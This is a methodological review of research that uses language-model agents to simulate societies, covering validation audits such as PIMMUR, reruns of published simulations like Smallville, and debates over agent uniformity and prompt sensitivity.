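|---|---|---|
| Judgement by people or a language model | 12 | 2 |
| Well-known social patterns | 14 | 6 |
| Data from people | 12 | 4 |
| Earlier models, compared subjectively | 1 | 3 |
| Earlier models, compared objectively | 1 | 2 |
| Internal consistency | 1 | 3 |

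Some papers had more than one main check, so the first column adds up to 41.

The most common check was to look for a well-known pattern. This check is also the most exposed to data leakage, because researchers have written so much about such patterns. Using a language model to judge these simulations is circular, and GPT-4 gave scores that were too high when Goel and Zhu used it to rate long-running characters.

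Larooij and Törnberg treat both human judgement and comparison with known patterns as mostly subjective checks. They count 15 papers that relied on subjective checks alone and 22 that used them as their primary method. They also see some improvement over older agent-based models, since roughly half the papers included an objective comparison with outside evidence.

Smallville appears under two of the five kinds of check. The ranking of interview answers counts as human judgement, and the measurements of how news spread and agents became acquainted count as a comparison with known social patterns. That places it among the 15 papers with only subjective checks. The second label is generous, because Park and colleagues had no human data to compare with their measurements.

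### Whether the check suits the purpose

Because an objective check can still test the wrong thing, Larooij and Törnberg also asked whether each paper's validation suited the purpose of its model. Their minimum standard is that researchers must test the mechanism or outcome they want to explain, use evidence from people or from experiments registered in advance, and report several runs.

They conclude that even papers with objective measures and human data rarely establish operational validity. Their example is a simulation built to study how a platform's algorithms affect its users. If the researchers test only whether the posts read like real posts, they learn little about the algorithms' effects. The researchers would need to test whether the agents share posts, react to what they see and form connections as real users do.

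This verdict is harder to check than the counts in the table because Larooij and Törnberg do not say how many of the 35 papers passed. They argue that having a single coder matters less in their review because the task was to classify methods. This argument is reasonable for the counts, but two careful readers could easily disagree about whether a check suits a model's purpose.

Most of the papers relied on a single run, which Larooij and Törnberg compare to drawing general conclusions from a single case study. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) similarly argues that researchers often present a few selected transcripts as evidence of realism and seldom measure how much their results vary between runs.

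Cost is part of the explanation. Larooij and Törnberg imagine 100 agents that each have 10 interactions in each of 100 steps. This takes 100,000 requests to the model, and with 100 tokens in each direction a run would have cost $5 on OpenAI's cheapest model in June 2025, or $100 on the stronger GPT-4.1. Trying ten values for each of two settings, with ten repeats of every combination, takes 1,000 runs, which comes to $5,000 or $100,000. (They give the second figure as half a million dollars, which does not follow from their own prices.)

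Many research groups therefore can't afford a full sweep of the settings. But ten repeats of the basic simulation would cost only $50 or $1,000, so cost is a weak reason for reporting a single run of a simulation this size. It is a better reason in the case of Smallville, where the run cost thousands of dollars.

Even a study with good human data can miss a problem if it compares only averages. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 simulation studies and checked whether researchers had measured how much agents differ from one another. Most of the studies compared their results with real data, but fewer than half examined variation, and most of those that did found less of it than among people. In one example, a game in which players choose a number, GPT-4 favoured 33, 50 and 66, as people do, so comparing only the most popular choices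 would have shown a good match, but GPT-4 chose other numbers far less often than people did.

### The six PIMMUR criteria

The literature grew so quickly that a review of 35 papers soon covered only a small sample of it. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) reports that a Google Scholar search for "LLM social simulation" on 31 March 2026 returned 4,200 results for that year alone. Many of these will be irrelevant, since a search engine counts any page that matches the words.

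*PIMMUR* registered its plan in advance and searched four databases for papers from December 2022 to May 2026. The search found 2,575 records, of which 350 papers were kept, containing 576 studies. Language models did most of the reading. Three models voted on which papers to include, and their vote matched the decision of two human reviewers on 97 of 100 randomly sampled records.

PIMMUR is an acronym of six criteria, which the auditors drew up after a pilot review of 39 papers.

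| Criterion | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality, values or role | Agents differ only in name and number of friends |
| Interaction | Agents respond to what other agents say or do | A lone agent reads that ten peers chose option A |
| Memory | Agents keep something from one round to the next | Each agent rewords a message once and passes it on |
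| Minimal control | The prompt does not push agents towards the reported result | The prompt in a fake-news study asks agents to show confirmation bias |
| Unawareness | Models cannot tell from the instructions what the experiment is about | The instructions describe a standard Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Realism | Researchers compare the results with evidence from people | Researchers compare the agents' friendships only with a mathematical theory |

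Whether a prompt breaks the minimal-control rule depends on the research question. Giving most agents selfish personalities would predetermine the outcome of a general study of the public goods game, but it is part of the design if the study is about how selfish people play.

A single varied attribute, such as occupation, is enough to meet the profile criterion, and any exchange of messages is enough for interaction. The realism criterion is harder to meet, but it depends on what the researchers compared their results with, regardless of how close the match was. A study that meets it has therefore tested its validity in some way, but may have found it poor. The Hurricane Dorian simulation, for example, would presumably meet the criterion.

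### What the audit found

The table shows the percentage of studies that met each criterion, for the whole audit and for the three groups closest to the 2023 studies. The auditors name Smallville as an example of open-ended societies, which researchers run to see what emerges. Xiao and colleagues' pollution runs resemble the crisis simulations, and their rumour runs resemble the studies of how information and misinformation spread.

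| Criterion | All (576 studies) | Open-ended societies (10) | Crises (16) | Spread of information (31) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | 85.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 89.3 |
| Interaction | 92.6 | 100.0 | 93.3 | 100.0 |
| Memory | 83.5 | 100.0 | 88.9 | 57.1 |
| Minimal control | 46.7 | 37.5 | 63.6 | 34.6 |
| Unawareness | 37.7 | 87.5 | 27.3 | 30.8 |
| Realism | 36.1 | 0.0 | 62.5 | 69.0 |

These percentages exclude studies that did not report enough to be judged on a criterion. The auditors regard the percentages as upper limits because they think researchers who leave out details such as their prompts are more likely to have broken the rules.

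Only 14 studies, or 2.4 per cent, met all six criteria, and 91.1 per cent clearly failed at least one. Few studies would meet all six even if each criterion were fairly easy to meet. If meeting one had no bearing on meeting another, the rates in the first column would multiply to about 4 per cent. The rates for individual criteria are more informative. Researchers usually give their agents different characters and let them interact and remember, but most do not keep the prompts neutral, disguise the experiment or compare the results with human behaviour.

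None of the open-ended societies that the auditors could classify met the realism criterion, compared with 62.5 per cent of the crisis simulations. One likely reason is that real crises leave records, such as where people went during a hurricane. Researchers who simulate a town to see what happens have no particular real outcome to compare it with.

Both groups are small, and excluding the unclear cases makes them smaller. The 87.5 per cent of open-ended societies that met the unawareness criterion is probably seven studies out of eight, and the 27.3 per cent of crisis simulations is probably three out of eleven, so one more study either way would change these figures considerably.

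### Whether models recognise the experiment

To test unawareness, the auditors gave each study's instructions to six models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They then told each model to forget the instructions and name the social phenomenon the user was studying. Three models judged whether the answers were right.

The six models identified the purpose of the experiment in 65.2 per cent of cases. The rate was highest for strategic games, at about 84 per cent, and only 25 per cent for open-ended societies. A study fails the criterion if at least three of the six models identify its purpose, so the pass rate of 37.7 per cent differs slightly from the 34.8 per cent of cases in which a model did not identify the purpose.

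Recognition is easier in the test than in a simulation, because the model is told that someone is studying it and asked whether the instructions replicate a known experiment. Agents in a simulation get no such hint. The dispute over the naming game also showed that recognition need not change what an agent does. The test can therefore show that a study is open to data leakage, but not that leakage produced its result. The auditors reran five published simulations partly to find out whether leakage had produced their results.

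The test also uses new models to assess old studies. A simulation from 2023 can fail because GPT-5.6 Terra recognises the experiment, even if the simulation's agents ran on GPT-3.5 and would not have recognised it. Current models are the right ones to test when planning a new simulation, but for assessing a published result, the model that produced it would be better.

In the pilot review, five older models, including GPT-4o, identified the experiment in 50.8 per cent of cases. The rate has since risen to 65.2 per cent, which the auditors attribute to the greater ability of newer models. They warn that the problem is getting worse. Their explanation is plausible, but the pilot used a different and much smaller set of papers, and the larger set may contain more experiments that are easy to recognise. Giving the same instructions to the older and newer models would separate the two explanations.

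### Whether prompts steer the agents

To check for minimal control, *The PIMMUR Principles* gave the same six models each study's prompts and stated goal, and had them judge whether any instruction pushed the agents towards that goal. On average, the models flagged 50.6 per cent of the prompts. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that half the prompts "pre-determined the outcome", which the models' judgements cannot establish.

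The models differed widely. GPT-5.6 Terra accepted 28.0 per cent of the prompts as neutral and Gemini 3.7 Flash accepted 73.1 per cent. The auditors compared each model's answers with a human verdict on 33 simulations from 20 randomly chosen papers, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

When the auditors selected papers for the review, the models' decisions matched people's on 97 per cent of the sample. Chance alone would have produced 67.3 per cent agreement, so kappa was (0.97 − 0.673) ÷ (1 − 0.673), or 0.91, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

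The average kappa for steering was 0.49, ranging from 0.24 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 0.61 for Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8. If chance agreement was about 50 per cent, a model and the human verdict agreed on roughly three simulations in four. This moderate agreement is enough to show that steering is common, but not to determine exactly how common.

The models' errors also lean towards failing studies. The models often flagged personality traits, which people accepted as a normal way to make agents differ, so the true pass rate may be higher than 46.7 per cent. The auditors calculated kappa for single models, but a study fails if three of the six models flag it, and that vote may be more or less reliable than a single model.

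### Smallville and the island town

The scores in this table come from applying the audit's rules to the two 2023 papers, not from the audit itself. The unawareness entries are guesses about how the recognition test would turn out.

| Criterion | Smallville | Xiao and colleagues' island town |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Met | Met |
| Interaction | Met | Met |
| Memory | Met | Met |
| Minimal control | Met for the spread of news, doubtful for the party | Probably met |
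| Unawareness | Probably met | Doubtful |
| Realism | Not met | Not met |

Both studies easily meet the first three criteria, since their agents have individual characters, talk to one another and store memories.

The auditors judge minimal control by asking whether a simulation would still run without an instruction but would probably lose its result. Smallville would have run without Isabella's planted intention, but probably with no party. The spread of news is different, because any study of how news travels has to start with someone who knows it, and the researchers did not instruct the other agents to pass it on.

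In the island town, Xiao and colleagues scripted what the four rumour-mongers did, but not what their listeners did. The four had the same task in both rumour runs, so their instructions cannot explain why the rumour spread further in one than in the other. The main doubt is that Xiao and colleagues do not explain how they tried to make the model less harmless. If they instructed it to behave badly or distrust others, those instructions could have shaped the response to the crisis.

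Smallville's prompts describe ordinary days in a town and do not resemble a textbook experiment. A model from 2026 might still link the names Isabella Rodriguez and Hobbs Cafe to the study, because the study is now famous. The original agents could not have made that link, because their model came out before the paper. Changing the names would make the link less likely in a replication with a current model.

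The island town is easier to identify. If a model is given text about lead in a town's water and asked what the user is studying, it would probably answer "the public's reaction to a contamination crisis", and it might well mention Flint.

Neither study meets the realism criterion. The crowdworkers who answered questions in the voices of Smallville's agents provided human responses, but not a record of how townspeople behave. Xiao and colleagues have a slightly better case. They cite published findings on rumour networks, which a lenient coder might accept as a benchmark, although only one of their two rumour runs matched those findings.

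None of the six criteria requires researchers to repeat a simulation, so a study could meet all of them with a single run. Larooij and Törnberg's standard is stricter on this point, and neither 2023 study meets it for its main social results.

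## Published simulations rerun under stricter designs

*The PIMMUR Principles* ran five simulations with their original prompts and data, then again with the identified faults corrected. The runs used models from 2023 and 2024, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.

### Fake news and the telephone game

In *From Skepticism to Acceptance* (2024), Liu, Chen and colleagues simulated how a false story spreads through a group. They wanted to know whether agents would show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. But they wrote in the prompt that humans often have this bias and that the agents should "demonstrate a similar tendency".

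The rerun had 30 agents, two of whom knew the story at the start. In each of 20 rounds, every agent talked to three others, reflected on what it had heard and decided whether to believe it. The auditors used six stories and ran each one three times. An average of 56.1 per cent of agents believed the story at the end with the instruction, compared with 32.8 per cent without it, a difference of 23.3 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 11.5 to 35.1). A difference of 16.1 points remained after the auditors reworded the prompts, so the original wording is unlikely to explain the effect.

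The reported t and P values are inconsistent. A t of 4.35 from 18 pairs of runs corresponds to a P value of about 0.0004, but the paper gives 0.011. An unpaired test on the reported averages and spreads would give 0.011, so the auditors may have combined figures from two different tests. The difference and its interval are a better guide, though the interval may be too narrow because it seems to have been calculated as if three runs of the same story were independent.

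The instruction accounted for much of the belief, though a third of the agents still believed the stories without it. Removing it did not necessarily make the agents behave more like people. When a story contained a scientific error, such as a claim about hurricanes at the equator, the agents rejected it using the model's knowledge of geography, which some people in a real town would lack. In nearly all of these runs, every agent disbelieved the story within five rounds.

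Results from the telephone game, in which a message changes as players pass it along a chain, also depended on an instruction. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents*, told their agents to pass the message on "as accurately as possible". When the auditors removed these words, the message lost its meaning faster over a chain of 15 agents. The estimated effect was 0.011 on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. If that is the extra loss at each step, it adds up to about 0.15 over the chain.

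The auditors also told some agents to be as inaccurate as possible, and reported no statistically significant difference between these agents and those given no instruction (P = 0.079). The two groups may still have behaved differently, because the estimated difference is 0.044, which is four times the effect of removing the accuracy instruction but much less precise. An instruction to be accurate is realistic if the chain represents messengers, who are usually asked to be accurate, but not if it represents gossip.

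### Social balance among three people

In 1946, the psychologist Fritz Heider proposed social balance theory, the idea that people find some combinations of friends and enemies uncomfortable and change them. Suppose Lena is friends with both Omar and Ruth, who are enemies. Lena can balance the group by turning against one of them, or Omar and Ruth can make peace.

To check whether a group of three is balanced, count each friendship as +1 and each enmity as −1, then multiply:

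| Lena and Omar | Lena and Ruth | Omar and Ruth | Product | Balanced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends | Friends | Friends | +1 | Yes |
| Friends | Enemies | Enemies | +1 | Yes |
| Friends | Friends | Enemies | −1 | No |
| Enemies | Enemies | Enemies | −1 | Only under a later, looser version of the theory |

Cisneros-Velarde (2024), in *Large Language Models can Achieve Social Balance*, told each of three agents how all three felt about one another and had them update their own feelings over ten rounds. There were 64 possible starting arrangements, because each agent could feel positive or negative about each of the other two. Only five of these are balanced if balance requires both members of each pair to feel the same way about each other, so about 8 per cent of groups began in balance.

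When the auditors reran this design, 60.7 per cent of groups ended in balance. The auditors then gave the agents different personalities and stopped telling each agent how the other two felt about each other, so the agents had to work this out from conversation. The share of balanced groups fell by 26.3 points (interval 21.0 to 31.6) to 34.4 per cent.

The auditors say that the balance "vanishes", which is too strong for a result of 34.4 per cent. However, the remaining balance may have little to do with Heider's theory, because three mutual friends count as balanced and the agents in the stricter version were friendlier and tried to keep their ties. An agent with two friends who disliked each other typically remarked on the problem and stayed friends with both, as many people do.

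The auditors tested the changes in an ablation. Adding conversation made almost no difference. Balance was 14 points lower than in the original in the version with varied personalities, and 26 points lower in the version that concealed the purpose of the experiment. The auditors conclude that awareness of the theory mattered most. That follows if they tested each change separately, but they call the versions "incremental". If each version kept the earlier changes, concealing the purpose lowered balance by only about 12 points, compared with 14 for varied personalities.

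The auditors also measured feelings differently. The original agents answered positive or negative, while the new ones wrote descriptions that a simple program scored for positive and negative words. The program could score a polite description of an enemy as friendship, which might make a balanced group appear unbalanced.

The evidence that agents recognised the theory is mixed. The auditors report that agents in the original design frequently cited Heider's theory in their reasoning. Cisneros-Velarde searched 230,400 responses from the larger Llama 3 model and found the phrase "social balance" in three. The word "dissonance", which names the discomfort that imbalance is supposed to cause, appeared in 13.8 per cent of responses in one version.

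The wording of the prompt in the original experiment made an even larger difference than the stricter design. With the same model and the same rule for updating feelings, 76.6 per cent of groups reached balance when the prompt used the word "relationship", 100 per cent when it used "appraisal" and 18.8 per cent when it used "opinion". The auditors' figure of 60.7 per cent for the original design matches none of these.

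### Conformity and the growth of a network

The herd effect is the tendency to adopt an answer because others have chosen it. In *Herd Behavior*, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) showed an agent a multiple-choice question and told it how many other agents had picked each answer. In the auditors' stricter version, the agent had to infer the majority view by discussing the question with other agents that had been prompted to favour a particular answer.

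The odds that agents changed their answers were about 1.54 times as high in the original design, where they saw the count, as they were after discussion. If 30 per cent of agents changed their answers after discussion, for example, about 40 per cent would do so after seeing the count.

This result agrees with the original study, which found that conformity depends on how the other agents' answers are presented. A bare count can also be realistic, as when someone chooses a restaurant by its online rating. There is no reason to expect the same amount of conformity when someone discusses the choice with three friends instead.

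The fifth result held up under a stricter design. In many human networks, most people have a few ties and a few people have a great many. One explanation is preferential attachment, in which newcomers prefer to form ties with people who already have many. De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia simulated this in *Emergence of Scale-Free Networks in Social Interactions among Large Language Models* (2023). Their agents joined a network one at a time and chose friends from a list of names and friend counts. The researchers had to keep changing the names because otherwise almost all the agents linked to the same few.

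In the stricter version, newcomers did not see friend counts. They talked to every existing member, wrote a one-sentence impression of each and then chose up to three friends. The auditors described the resulting distribution with a power law:

share of agents with *k* ties ∝ *k*^−α

In a power law with an exponent α of 2, agents with 20 ties are a quarter as common as agents with 10. The auditors estimated α at 1.90 for the original design and 2.13 for their own, and neither network differed detectably from a power law. Rewording the prompts gave estimates of 2.14 and 2.23.

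The match is looser than it appears from these figures, because the interval for the difference between the first two is −0.37 to 0.84. The networks were also small. A network of 300 agents needs 44,850 conversations if every newcomer talks to everyone already in it, and a network of the original size, 2,500 agents, would have needed about 3.1 million.

The mechanism behind the pattern must have changed, since newcomers could no longer see which agents were popular. Perhaps some agents made a better impression, and those who joined early had more chances to make one. A study of the distribution of ties alone would have missed the change in mechanism.

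Other researchers have found that the shape of such networks depends on the set-up. In *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs* (2024), agents who saw only friend counts formed star-shaped networks, with a few hubs at the centre. Other simulations in the study varied temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The networks matched the distribution expected from preferential attachment at a temperature of 1.5, but not at 0.5. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) also reports preferential attachment.

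### What the five reruns establish

Four of the five results weakened, but a random sample of the 576 studies in the audit might have held up better. The auditors chose these papers because each broke at least one of two criteria, by steering the agents or by revealing the purpose of the experiment. They also required complete code and a claim about human behaviour.

The fake-news and telephone reruns are the easiest to interpret because the main comparison in each removes only one instruction. The other three reruns changed several things at once. In the herd experiment, for example, agents in a discussion could hear arguments as well as opinions, so it is unclear whether hiding the count or adding the arguments reduced conformity.

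None of the five comparisons includes human data. They show that the results depend on the design, but not which version is closer to human behaviour. Researchers could find out by having groups of real people pass on the same messages or discuss the same questions.

At least one of the original papers also makes a narrower claim than the auditors suggest. The auditors say that all five papers compare their agents with people, and they exempt studies that are only about the behaviour of AI systems. But Cisneros-Velarde mainly studies how language models handle positive and negative ties, partly because such models may soon have to work together. The original result on that question still holds for the prompts and models in the study.

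The auditors acknowledge other ways to meet their criteria, and that they have no method for removing what a model has already learned. They suggest using models trained only on old texts, such as the "vintage" model Talkie-13B, whose training data ends around 1930. That data could not include Heider's 1946 paper, so any balance among the model's agents would need another explanation.

### Changing the prompt, the model or the seed

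A more direct test of a simulation is to change one detail at a time and run each version many times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in a run. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) did this with a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma between two agents, running each version 30 times on each of four models.

They gave every agent the persona of a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff, but varied whether the persona was written as a plain paragraph, a bulleted description or a table. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time with the plain paragraph and 23.0 per cent with the bullets. They also varied how they introduced the game and presented the record of earlier rounds. The table gives the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points.

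| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Introduction to the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Record of earlier rounds | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

Gemini's differences in the last two rows could be due to chance. The effects of persona format are far too large to be due to chance, although the formats may not have been perfectly equivalent. A list of strategic traits might emphasise selfishness more than a paragraph does.

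The effect was usually larger when agents played each other, although it was smaller for DeepSeek. Switching the persona from the paragraph to the bullets changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27.1 points against simple programs with fixed strategies and 75.2 points when two GPT-5.2 agents played each other. Part of this increase occurs because both players received the new persona, but defection by one agent can also prompt the other to defect, round after round.

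A model's sensitivity in one simulation poorly predicts its sensitivity in another. Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network of 100 agents and measured how strongly agents favoured others with similar opinions. Writing personas as prose instead of bullet points changed this measure by 0.194 for GPT-5.2 but by 0.002 for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose cooperation had changed most in the game.

In an earlier position paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), the same team argued that the checks a simulation needs depend on the claim being made. A researcher looking for ideas needs only to show that a pattern does not depend on one prompt, seed or model. Someone who claims to explain a social process needs to vary much more of the design, and someone advising on policy needs the most thorough checks. This is sensible, although passing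 every check would not establish that a simulation is valid.

Some results hold up. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti and colleagues had agents share a resource that runs out if they take too much. Only the most powerful models could sustain it, and even the best succeeded less than 54 per cent of the time. Curvo repeated the main experiments in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) and confirmed the gap between large and small models. The small models failed unless a prompt encouraged them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents* (2026) reports that a simulated epidemic was robust to changes in its prompts, but describes this work as a first step and notes that testing many prompts can be prohibitively expensive.

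Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) recommend counting each population of interacting agents as a single observation. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, they put eight copies of one model through 30 rounds of conversation about a budget. Afterwards, the copies' answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire had shifted about 0.18 points per trait more than those of copies that had not talked. Copies that wrote privately for the same number of turns showed about three-quarters of that extra shift, so most of it may come from accumulating text rather than from meeting others. The recommendation is sound either way, because agents in one run influence one another.

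### Running Smallville again

*Infected Smallville* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a rerun of Smallville. The study tested how news of a disease would affect the town's social life, and it included three control runs in which nothing unusual happened. These runs used GPT-4.1-mini and the same 25 characters, with Isabella again planning her Valentine's Day party.

Choi and colleagues also had the model reason step by step and answer in a fixed format, because invalid answers had often sent agents to a default destination such as the park. In the original software, the model gave a yes-or-no answer on whether to start a conversation. They found this "overly sensitive to minor variations in prompts" and replaced it with a score that the software converted into a probability. The sensitivity is worrying because all news in the original town spread through conversation.

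| | Original run | Control run 1 | Control run 2 | Control run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents who knew about the party | 13 | 13 | 12 | 13 |
| Guests, not counting Isabella | 5 | 8 | 6 | 8 |

The party took place every time, and about half the town knew of it. Five agents (Ayesha, Giorgio, Klaus, Maria and Sam) came in all three control runs, although Ayesha, Klaus and Sam had not known Isabella at the start. The agreement is encouraging because a result is more convincing when it survives many changes made at once, although if it had disappeared, the reason would have been hard to identify.

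However, the counts are not strictly comparable. Park and colleagues asked the agents about the party at the end of the simulation, while Choi and colleagues searched the agents' memories five minutes before the party began. They also counted as a guest anyone who visited the café during party hours, which could include ordinary customers. Three runs is also a small sample, since even if the party took place in only half of all possible runs, three runs would all include it one time in eight.

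In three matching runs, the agents read an article about swine flu the night before the party. Only one or two agents then visited the café, and Isabella postponed the party in two of the three runs. The prompt strongly encouraged this response because it included an instruction to consider how the news might affect each character's social interactions and a statement that some neighbours had seemed unwell. In a single run with an article about diabetes, seven guests came, which suggests that the agents were not simply reacting to any bad news about health.

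No one appears to have published a test that changes Smallville's model, prompts or seed one at a time. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* warns that a single word in a persona can fundamentally alter an agent's behaviour, and has students explore this with the Smallville framework, but gives no measurements. Choi and colleagues did not track the news of Sam's candidacy or the growth of the acquaintance network, so it is unknown whether either result would recur.

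## Arguments about what these simulations can show in principle

Rerunning a simulation can show that one result depends on its design, but not whether better models or designs would solve the problem, or whether some questions cannot be studied with agents that run on a language model. Researchers disagree about this, and much of the disagreement concerns how far simulated people differ from one another.

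### The average persona

Wu and colleagues argue that language models behave like an "average persona". Training rewards a model for predicting likely text, which favours common views and reactions over rare ones. But many group outcomes depend on the people with rare views and reactions, so a simulation can match the average person and still get the group's outcome wrong.

Wu and colleagues cite Granovetter's threshold model of crowds, in which changing one neighbour was enough to stop a protest. Larger crowds show that an average can hide differences that determine whether a protest spreads. In one crowd of 100 people, one will protest alone, another will join once 1 person has, another once 2 have, and so on up to someone who waits for 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and eventually all 100 are protesting. In a second crowd of 100, everyone waits for 50 others, so the protest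 never starts. The average thresholds are 49.5 and 50, so the two crowds would look almost identical to anyone who compared only the averages.

The agents don't have to be identical for a simulation to fail in this way. Suppose it gets the average of the first crowd right but makes the spread 10 per cent too narrow:

simulated threshold = 49.5 + 0.9 × (real threshold − 49.5)

The boldest person's threshold rises from 0 to 4.95, so again nobody starts. Before fine-tuning, the digital twins in the 19-study test had only 63 per cent of the human spread.

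Changing one person can stop the real protest too, so even a simulation with the right spread would often be wrong about a particular crowd. It might still get the range of outcomes across many crowds right.

Whether models are this uniform has to be tested. Hu and colleagues found in SimBench that instruction-tuned models did worse than untuned ones when opinion was divided. Wu and colleagues also cite a survey study by Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in which simulated Americans' answers were close to the real averages but varied too little. When the study used the simulated answers to estimate how responses depend on people's characteristics, 48 per cent of the estimates differed significantly from those based on real respondents.

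Uniformity may not be a permanent feature of language models, however. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* describes simulated social networks running on small open models. With the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, every agent gave the same initial answer to two of three divisive questions, despite their different personas. The researchers then fine-tuned 25 versions of the model on posts from different kinds of social media users. Agents using these versions disagreed from the start and changed their opinions almost four times as often. The study had no human baseline for opinions, so it doesn't show whether this amount of disagreement was realistic.

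### Limits on what researchers should claim

Wu and colleagues think researchers can keep using the method if they limit their claims. If a simulation gets the average right but has too little spread, they argue, researchers can describe general patterns in the group, but should be more cautious about exact proportions and should not read much into what a single agent does. If the average is wrong too, researchers may learn little about people from the simulation.

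The threshold example shows that the first of these permissions is too broad. Whether a protest happens is a general pattern, yet simulating the uniform crowd gives the wrong result even though its average is nearly right. Researchers should therefore start with another test that Wu and colleagues suggest, and ask whether they could still answer their question if every agent were the average person. They probably could if they wanted to know which way average opinion will move, but not if they were studying polarisation, tipping points or the influence of a minority. Of the 21 studies that Wu and colleagues reviewed, nine addressed questions that depend heavily on differences between people, and only four of those nine checked both the average and the variation.

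In Xiao and colleagues' island town, the rise in hospital visits would probably pass this test, since an average resident might well see a doctor after drinking polluted water. The calls to protest would not, because they came from a few unusual agents. The test is harder to apply when researchers are running the simulation to find out whether a few unusual people matter. They could at least vary how much the agents differ from one another and see whether the result changes.

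### The case for working on the problems

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, agree that models vary too little but regard this as one of five problems that researchers can work on.

| Problem | Example | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity: answers are too alike | In a number game, models nearly always chose 19 or 20, while people's median choice was 17 | Put interviews in the prompt; make the model's output more random |
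| Bias: some groups come out wrong | A model trained to avoid stereotypes may make half of all chief executives women, although men hold about 90 per cent of top jobs at the largest US companies | Give detailed backgrounds instead of labels; correct only the biases that reduce accuracy |
| Sycophancy: answers aim to please | GPT-4 trusted another player more when told that it needed to, while people did not | Ask the model to predict as an expert instead of playing the person |
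| Alienness: human-like results come from unlike processes | Models match broad personality patterns but not answers to single questions | Simulate underlying traits; study how the model works internally |
| Generalisation: accuracy may not carry over to new situations | Most tests use well-known surveys and well-studied populations | Test on data the model cannot have seen |

The remedy for sycophancy, asking a model to forecast how 1,000 people will answer a question, is hard to use in a simulated town because it leaves no agents to meet and influence each other. Researchers could draw each agent's actions from such forecasts, but they would need a new forecast whenever the situation changed.

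The best evidence that Anthis and colleagues cite comes from Hewitt and colleagues (2024), who tested GPT-4 on 70 preregistered survey experiments with representative samples of Americans. GPT-4's predictions of the average effects correlated at 0.91 with the real ones, after adjustment for measurement error. Anthis and colleagues describe this as predicting 91 per cent of the variation, but a correlation of 0.91 accounts for about 83 per cent (0.91²).

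Laypeople scored 0.84 on the same measure, so many of the effects were fairly easy to guess. Anthis and colleagues point out that Hewitt and colleagues did not report how GPT-4 did on the effects that people found hard to predict, which matter most for discovery. A high correlation also doesn't mean the predicted effects are the right size, as the exaggerated effects in the 1,000-person study showed.

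*LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence* accepts the predictive result but denies that it justifies replacing human participants. The paper argues that a simulated outcome can come from three sources: recall of the training text, following the prompt, or real interaction between agents. Accurate predictions do not show which source produced them. Maria's invitation to Klaus in Smallville, for example, could have come from any of the three. This is a serious objection to using simulations to explain behaviour, but less so to using them only to forecast it.

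Anthis and colleagues recommend using simulations now for pilot studies and exploratory work, and leaving complete studies without human participants for later. Stanford HAI's *Social Science Moves In Silico* reports Anthis's view that one more year of work could bring substantial improvements. On the General Social Survey, however, a much newer model has made the interview agents in the 1,000-person study only slightly more accurate.

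### Explicit rules written by a language model

The agents' decisions would be hard to trace even with better prompts and training. *Beyond Black-Box Agents* (Tang and Törnberg, 2026) avoids this problem by taking the language model out of the simulation. A researcher describes the people, the setting and the decision to be studied. The language model proposes variables and rules, which the researcher can revise or reject, and then writes the code for a conventional agent-based model.

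They first tested the method on Schelling's segregation model. The language model proposed this rule:

signal = α × share of neighbours in one's own group + (1 − α) × share of neighbouring squares that are vacant

An agent moves if the signal is below its preference for a homogeneous neighbourhood. In runs with 300 agents on a board of 400 squares, the two groups separated into clusters, as in Schelling's model.

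Tang and Törnberg say that the vacancy term makes a hidden assumption visible without altering the core mechanism. But adding the term can reverse the decisions agents make under Schelling's rule. Suppose α is 0.5 and the preference is 0.3. An agent with six vacant squares around it and two neighbours, both from the other group, has a signal of 0.375 and stays. An agent with eight neighbours, four of them from its own group, has a signal of 0.25 and moves. Under Schelling's rule, the first would move and the second would stay.

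The method's main advantage is that anyone can inspect its explicit rules. A reader can find the oddity, for example, by reading one line and doing some arithmetic. The rules also run quickly and take little computing power, so researchers can repeat a simulation many times and change one number at a time.

The test is weak evidence that the model can discover mechanisms, because the prompt named racial segregation as the topic and stated that people prefer homogeneous neighbourhoods. Tang and Törnberg also acknowledge that the training text may have included Schelling's model. They therefore ran a second test on the "spiral of silence", the theory that people who believe they are in the minority keep quiet for fear of isolation.

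The language model wrote a rule in which agents lose confidence when they see too little support for their opinion, and fall silent when their confidence is low enough. The simulated network had 80 agents representing people and 20 representing AI accounts that always spoke. About 80 per cent of the people in the minority fell silent. When the network made minority opinions more visible, the gap between the two sides shrank and eventually disappeared, although more of the majority then kept quiet.

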